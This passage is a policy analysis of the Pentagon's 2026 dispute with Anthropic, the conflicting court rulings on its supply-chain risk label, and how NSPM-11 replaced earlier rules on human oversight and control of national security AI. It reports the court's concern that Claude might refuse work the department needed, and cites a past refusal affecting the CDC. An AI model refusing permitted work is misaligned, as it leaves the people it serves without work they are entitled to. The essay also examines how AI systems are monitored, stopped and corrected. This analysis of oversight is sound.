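Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The suppliers' full contracts do not appear to be public, but OpenAI released part of its agreement shortly after Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes. Under the published text, its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This condition is weaker than it looks, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to select every target. OpenAI also said the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes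 would not loosen the limits. If so, the contract could preserve parts of a policy that the government has since withdrawn.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each statute had its own route for a challenge. The results conflict only in part.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
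|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: Anthropic wins a temporary block | 8 April 2026: the court refuses to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: the label is unlawful | 25 September 2026: the label stands, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

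In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had broken the procurement statute and that his decision was arbitrary. She rejected the fifth claim, which was based on the separation of powers.

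The government's evidence was thin. It gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after it had taken two of the three measures that Anthropic challenged. The Pentagon had suspected that the company kept access to Claude after installing it in a national security system, but it later backed away from this claim, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's hostile statements to the press. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted even that, since Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential days before calling it a danger, and the Pentagon kept seeking a contract with it afterwards.

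The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), concerned only Hegseth's determination under section 4713. The judges refused to suspend the label because they did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the label, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

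Katsas wrote that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The company admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it might design the model to refuse work the department considered necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions and "no quarrel" with the San Francisco judgment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that, for the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send updates.

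The majority identified a real risk. Anthropic cannot enforce its contract terms through software, but training shapes what Claude will do, and an officer cannot easily predict every refusal. The court also relied on past refusals. In one case in the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That case shows that refusals happen, but it is little evidence that the company would engineer them to defeat a military operation.

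The problem with the ruling is that its reasoning could apply to any supplier of AI models, since they all train their models and can update them. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic objects that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The Secretary must still find that no milder measure is reasonably available, which should protect most suppliers. But the majority accepted that finding here even though, as Lin pointed out in March, the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude.

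For now, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own work and bar contractors from using Claude in that work. Other agencies can still use Claude. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, arguing that it raises no question of broad importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The full court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

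### Whether a contract can serve as an oversight rule

Trump could withdraw the framework with a signature, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, but neither party to a contract can normally rewrite it alone. If an agency had promised a supplier in 2025 that no model would take part in a nuclear decision without a person, the rescission of June 2026 would not by itself have cancelled that promise. It would have lasted until the contract ended or the agency found another supplier. NSPM-11 now contains clauses that limit what suppliers can ask for.

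Anthropic's contract would still have been a poor substitute for inspection. The company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could have learned of a breach only from an official, a contractor or the press. The framework at least assigned officials inside the agency to check compliance. A contract could do the same by requiring the agency to keep logs and letting its inspector general tell the supplier whether the agency had respected the limits. The supplier would not need to see classified missions.

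Anthropic's limits also covered much less than human oversight requires. They resembled the framework's bans, but did not require trained reviewers, realistic testing or enough time for reviewers to disagree. If officers approved a model's list of targets without properly checking it, the Pentagon could still argue that this was not autonomous warfare.

Even the ban on autonomous warfare depended on words the parties could read differently. Just Security argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and warns that vague language can hide the consequences of a company's position. A supplier might think the term covers any strike that nobody approves at the moment of firing, which is broader than the Pentagon's definition. A workable clause would therefore need to describe the permitted steps instead of relying on the term.

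Whether suppliers should set such rules depends on what they are limiting. A manufacturer that knows its crane fails above ten tonnes should say so, and doing so does not give it control of the building site. Amodei's claim that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also about what a product can safely do. Tests can support or refute it, and the limit should change if the model improves. But his argument that the law has not kept pace with AI surveillance concerns how much watching a free society should allow. Congress should decide that, because a company's answer would bind only the agencies that buy its product and could change with the company's management or its need for revenue.

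A company may still refuse to sell its product for uses it considers wrong. Thayer accepts that it may decline the government's business, and Lin accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. On those terms, a company that refuses loses a contract and shows Congress that someone who knows the technology sees a danger. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that insists on a limit may also lose its customers among defence contractors. If the ruling stands, few companies will want to ask for a limit that the Pentagon has not already accepted.

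## What NSPM-11 requires instead

NSPM-11 replaced the framework's detailed rules with four broad policies: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption and adaptation aim to bring commercial AI into use quickly. Assurance and accountability cover testing, control over AI systems and civil liberties, but the memorandum leaves most of the detail to later documents.

### Why the rescission covers the framework

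Section 3(f) of the White House memorandum "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, but the framework is almost certainly "associated guidance". NSM-25 ordered it by name, and the framework's scope section describes it as fulfilling the requirements of section 4.2 of NSM-25.

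The framework's own procedure for updates, through the Deputies Committee, governed how officials amended it and could not stop a president from withdrawing it.

The memorandum did not tell agencies to keep following the old minimum practices until new ones replaced them. From 5 June, no White House rule required an agency halfway through testing a watchlist tool to finish the test, though its own department's guidance might still have required it.

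### The old and new rules compared

| Subject | Framework | Public text of NSPM-11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine bans, plus any a department added | No censorship, embedded ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | Speech and surveillance reworded, most others dropped |
| High-impact category | A definition and seven listed activities | None | Left to later policy |
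| Testing | A realistic test before use, for high-impact tools | "Rigorous" testing across national security AI | Principle kept, methods left to later policy |
| Human oversight | "Appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions | AI must be designed to be "controllable" | Reworded |
| Operator training | Training and assessment on the specific product | A general AI curriculum | Reworded |
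| Named officials | Chief AI Officer, governance board, and privacy and civil liberties officials | Commanders, directors and agency heads | Specialist roles dropped, general accountability reworded |
| Waivers | For minimum practices, up to one year | For keeping a supplier, up to one year | Old waiver dropped, new one added |
| Inventories | Yearly, to the National Security Adviser | None | Left to later policy |
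| Public reporting | Waiver totals, oversight reports and added categories | None | Dropped, unless later policy restores it |
| Supplier control | No rule against disabling or altering systems | Suppliers must not be able to do either without approval | New |

Only the framework's ban on suppressing speech has a clear successor in NSPM-11, and the new ban is stricter in one way. The framework barred agencies from "unlawfully" suppressing speech. NSPM-11 drops that qualifier and forbids using AI to "censor free speech", so an agency that used a model to delete criticism of its director could not defend itself by showing that no statute forbade the deletion. NSPM-11 has no counterpart to the framework's protection for the right to a lawyer.

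NSPM-11's rule on surveillance partly replaces the framework's ban on tracking people solely for exercising their rights. An office could avoid that ban by giving a second reason for watching a protester. That no longer works, because the surveillance must now be authorised and lawful. But if a law allows an office to monitor people only because they protested, NSPM-11 does not forbid it, whereas the framework did.

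The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention emotion detection, guessing someone's religion from their face, casualty estimates, automated asylum decisions or unlabelled AI reports. A tool that refused asylum claims without an officer's involvement would not breach any specific rule in the text, although immigration law or a department's own policy might forbid it.

The sentence on censorship, bias and surveillance also covers only "American AI technologies". Read literally, it would not apply to an agency that used a foreign open-source model to censor people. The next sentence closes much of this gap by requiring all national security uses of AI to be consistent with the Constitution.

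NSPM-11 does not repeat the framework's instruction that military AI follow the 2023 Political Declaration, and refers only to "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance". The law of war still binds commanders, but the declaration is not legally binding, so it depends more on instructions like the framework's.

NSPM-11 extends testing from high-impact uses to all AI that national security agencies adopt, but it does not require that the testing come before use, take place in realistic conditions or involve anyone independent of the developers. The stated aims are the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems. Reliability includes whether a model gives wrong answers, but an agency could pursue all five aims without checking whether its staff notice those answers.

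NSPM-11 also drops the explicit duty to compare a tool's accuracy across demographic groups, but its requirement that AI be reliable is still a reason to make such comparisons. A watchlist tool that wrongly flags one group seven times as often as everyone else is less reliable for that group. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum criticises NSM-25 for its "ideological mandates", and officials might wrongly conclude from this that such comparisons are no longer welcome.

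### What "controllable" demands of a person

The phrase "human oversight" appears once in NSPM-11, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI "with little regard" for it. The closest requirement for US agencies is that their AI be designed to be controllable. The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and "take corrective action as needed".

This is closer to having a human on the loop than in it, because nobody has to approve anything, but it is looser than that, since the correction may come after the harm. Suppose software locks a suspicious account at 2 a.m., and an officer reads the log at nine and unlocks it. She has monitored the outcome and corrected it, and a seven-hour lockout may be tolerable. But if the software had put a traveller on a watchlist, he might have missed his flight before she corrected the error. After a mistaken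 missile strike, a correction can only help prevent another one.

The words "as needed" support a stricter interpretation for irreversible actions. Correcting such an action is useful only before it happens, so a system should count as controllable only if it can be stopped in time. An agency that wanted to move quickly could still argue that the definition sets no deadline.

The definition also does not mention a person, so a program that watches a model and shuts it down after an error would arguably satisfy it. That may be a sensible way to supervise software that works in milliseconds, but an agency could use the same argument to leave a much slower decision without human oversight.

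The requirement concerns how engineers design a system, not how an office uses it. A system could have a good stop button but nobody assigned to watch for problems. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets stress "real-time monitoring", yet some officials in GAO's survey did not know whether their projects would have it. An inspector could now reasonably ask those officials how the department will take corrective action if nobody is watching, but NSPM-11 does not expressly require an agency to assign someone to monitor the system.

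AI must also be "steerable", which means that someone can shape its internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. For example, engineers might train a model that summarises intelligence to leave out medical records. This lets the government influence what the model does, but it doesn't provide a check on whether a particular summary is right.

### Accountability without a named reviewer

NSPM-11 makes "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" responsible for ensuring that "these obligations are met at every level of command". The obligations in that paragraph concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, the Constitution and privacy. On a narrow reading, the clause does not cover an ordinary mistake, such as labelling a school as a barracks. Commanders would still be accountable for that mistake under the law of war and military discipline, as they were before AI.

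Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, reads the memorandum more broadly. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he describes commanders as responsible for ensuring that AI is used appropriately. His reading is better policy than the narrow one, and the memorandum's opening section supports it by tracing accountability from the democratic process down to the people who carry out a mission. But that section is a general statement of purpose, which is a weak basis for disciplining anyone.

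The framework required clear accountability for each AI-based decision or action. NSPM-11 places responsibility higher up, with department heads. The head of a department with hundreds of AI tools cannot know how often each one fails unless someone measures and reports it. The framework gave that work to a Chief AI Officer, a governance board and oversight officials. Many departments still have these positions and boards because civilian policy and other laws require them, but NSPM-11's public text gives them no specific task.

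NSPM-11 does not require an officer who sees a flag from a watchlist tool to read the file, record a reason or approve the flag before it takes effect. The framework did not clearly require these steps either, but it did require her agency to train her on that particular tool, counter overreliance, tell her how well the tool was performing and give her a way to escalate doubts. The change mainly removes the preparation that would have made her judgement useful.

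Training on particular products will also become harder. The White House reports that the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies in May 2026 to use their products on classified networks, and NSPM-11 calls for the newest models to be available "without delay". An officer who has learned that one model confuses similar Arabic names may know nothing useful about its replacement's weaknesses. The new curriculum must teach staff about AI's limitations, but the memorandum does not require a new assessment when the model changes.

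### Control over suppliers

NSPM-11 sets firmer limits on companies. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no supplier or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend. They must also ensure that no one can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The grammar leaves it unclear whether government approval would also permit a supplier to disable a system. The White House's summary applies the approval condition to disabling and degrading as well as modifying, which is more workable. A strict ban would be very hard to meet for a model that runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier would still be able to turn it off even if a contract forbade it.

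The rule can help human oversight because requiring approval gives the agency a chance to test a new version of a model before officers use it. Otherwise, a supplier could change the model overnight, and an officer might find that the tool she was trained on behaves differently. But requiring approval can also delay urgent changes. If a supplier discovers that its model invents details when summarising intercepted calls, it may have to leave the faulty version running until an official approves the repair. A good contract would therefore name someone who can approve an emergency fix at any hour.

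The rule also prevents a company from switching off its model, even if it learns of an unlawful use. The company could still complain or sue. There are good reasons not to let a supplier disable a system in the middle of a military operation, but the agency then has to be able to stop the system without the supplier, and its staff need to know when they should.

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four policies. Agencies may end a contract for default, meaning the company has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, meaning the government no longer wants the contract. The duty extends to subcontractors and applies as far as the law permits.

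Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this clause as an order to terminate contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Anthropic dispute makes such companies the obvious target, but the clause requires a repeated pattern. A company that asks for a limit once, is refused and signs anyway has hardly shown one. The clause also covers suppliers whose products are persistently unreliable or help agencies conduct unlawful surveillance. It does not define a pattern or give the supplier a hearing before the decision.

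Agencies may make exceptions where they need a supplier to "responsibly steward" national security, for example for a current operation, a test or the sharing of threat intelligence. Each exception can last up to one year and is subject to appropriate risk mitigation and "enhanced oversight". The agency head must personally report it in writing to the National Security Adviser and the President's science adviser within 30 days. The memorandum does not specify whether agencies can renew an exception.

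The White House will therefore learn whenever an agency keeps a supplier under one of these exceptions. The public text does not require a similar report when an agency uses an AI tool it has not tested.

### The documents due in September and October 2026

NSPM-11 called for most of its practical rules within 90 or 120 days.

| Document | Who prepares it | Deadline | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
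| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | 3 September | Whether a high-impact category, oversight duties and inventories return |
| Classified annex | Not specified | 3 September | Rules for sensitive uses |
| Update to Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of Defense | 3 September | Human judgment over weapons |
| Standard testing methods | Secretary of Defense, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Whether tests include the people who use a system |
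| Risk management strategy | The same three officials | 3 October | Baseline security practices for AI |
| Training curriculum | Secretary of Defense and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | What staff learn about AI's limitations |

The governance policy matters most for human oversight. Neither the committee nor OMB appears to have published it by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. They may have issued it privately, since NSPM-11 does not require publication. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, the committee is to keep its guidance on a government-wide portal, which is not necessarily public.

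The policy "should maximize consistency" with the civilian rules in M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If its drafters follow that instruction closely, they will restore much of the framework, including a high-impact category, minimum practices and waivers granted by a Chief AI Officer. They could also add the civilian requirement to publish a summary of each waiver. They would not restore the nine bans, because M-25-21 has no comparable list, and the qualifier "to the extent appropriate" would let them omit any of the other provisions.

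The committee's background gives some reason for doubt. President Trump re-established it in a separate memorandum a week after NSPM-11, mainly to set cybersecurity requirements. ExecutiveGov reports that a National Security Council staff member chairs it and that it includes representatives of the Department of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the NSA. Its members know how to keep intruders out of a system, but ensuring that an officer has enough time to disagree with the system is a different problem. ExecutiveGov does not mention any privacy or civil liberties official among the members.

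The risk strategy has a similar emphasis. Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the country's most critical AI systems, so it could cover hacking thoroughly but include little about people whom an AI system wrongly accuses. The testing methods are more promising because a standard test could measure how often operators catch planted errors, although NSPM-11 does not require this.

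The October deadlines for the testing methods and the strategy did not require publication either. The testing methods had to reach the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review, with publication afterwards only "where appropriate". The strategy also goes to White House officials for review before it is published.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but no other clause in the public text uses the term. The drafters may have removed a duty to respond to incidents, or moved it to the annex. The governance policy would be a natural place for such a duty, since the 2024 framework's rules on reporting and investigating misuse ended with the rest of the framework.

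### Later orders and agency rules

An executive order of 2 June 2026 does not fill the gap. The order is titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* and sets up a voluntary scheme for assessing what frontier models can do in cyber operations, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that developers can submit a powerful new model for a 30-day government review before its release. The review may find that a model can break into computer networks, but it will not show whether a border officer accepts the model's mistakes.

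A later order could make outside scrutiny harder. Crowell & Moring reports that on 20 November President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work or their communications with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold any communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. If a committee asked a supplier for messages about a targeting tool's error rate, the agency that used the tool could try to block their release by claiming privilege, and Congress would need time to challenge the claim.

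A search for the missing policy should also include the terms "super intelligence" and "SI". MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports that President Trump directed the executive branch to use them in place of AI in official documents. The new label does not change what NSPM-11 covers, because the memorandum uses a statutory definition of AI.

Agencies have meanwhile written some rules of their own. The clearest on human approval is a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to code that is critical to safety or security. For example, if AI rewrote the code that makes a drone return home after losing its radio link, an engineer would have to approve the new version first. Developers remain fully accountable for the code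 and must record which models they used.

The instruction covers how the Pentagon writes software, not how soldiers use it, and there is no sign that NSPM-11 prompted it. Still, it shows that a department committed to speed can require advance approval where a mistake would be serious. It also treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", and it would be good to apply the same rule to AI-generated target lists.

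MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the revised DHS directive lets the Chief AI Officer and designated intelligence officials require offices to retire tools that break the rules, a power NSPM-11 does not give anyone by name. But FedScoop notes that the department's chief privacy officer no longer has to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, only that it complies with them. A tool that combined many lawful searches into a detailed picture of someone's life might comply with those protections while still eroding them.

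### Looser rules or more caution

Commentators disagree about the direction of NSPM-11, partly because they compare it with different things. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum offers "lip service" to rights, gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them, and removes the framework's bans and minimum practices without comparable replacements.

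EPIC's account is largely right when checked against the framework. For example, NSPM-11 requires a watchlist tool to be reliable, controllable and lawful, but does not specify which assessment an official must complete to deploy it or who must sign that assessment. EPIC leaves out the governance policy that section 3(c) orders, which could restore many of those steps. But the order to write a policy did not protect anyone in the meantime, and the deadline has passed without a public text.

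EPIC also objects to the references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since the law protects many noncitizens too. The memorandum separately requires respect for the Constitution without limiting this to citizens, and a president cannot remove anyone's legal rights by using a narrower term. But an engineer who takes the phrase literally may build a tool that filters out citizens' records and leaves those of permanent residents exposed.

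The two contributors at CFR are more favourable. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the directive "neither deregulation nor acceleration" and thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. Half of that description is wrong, because the memorandum's policy section begins with a promise to "accelerate the development and use of AI". Nguyen also writes that AI systems must be tested before deployment, monitored while they run and cut off when they go wrong. Those would be excellent rules, but nothing in the text is as exact.

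His argument about who does the testing is stronger. The Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, whereas NSPM-11 builds up testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a condition of contracts. Testers with security clearances can try a model on the classified work it will do. But they may answer to the leaders who want to use it, and NSPM-11 does not require the independent evaluation that Nguyen expects.

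Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11, because both administrations wanted people to remain responsible for AI. This is true of their stated principles but much less true of procedure, where the framework's risk assessments, inventory and operator training have no publicly available equivalent in force. His judgement depends on whether officials take the accountability language seriously, and he doubts that others will trust this White House to do so.

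Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association, reads NSPM-11 and the order of 2 June together as a "more cautious, custodial stance". He compares them with the administration's earlier policies, which promised to remove regulatory barriers, and cites the new demand for rigorous testing. His reading is plausible by that comparison, especially for the voluntary review of new models. But the 2024 framework already required testing, so the demand is not a new restraint on national security agencies. Klare also counts the termination of contracts as a sign of caution. This argument fails because the termination clause restrains companies, including any that repeatedly insist on limits to how the government uses their AI.
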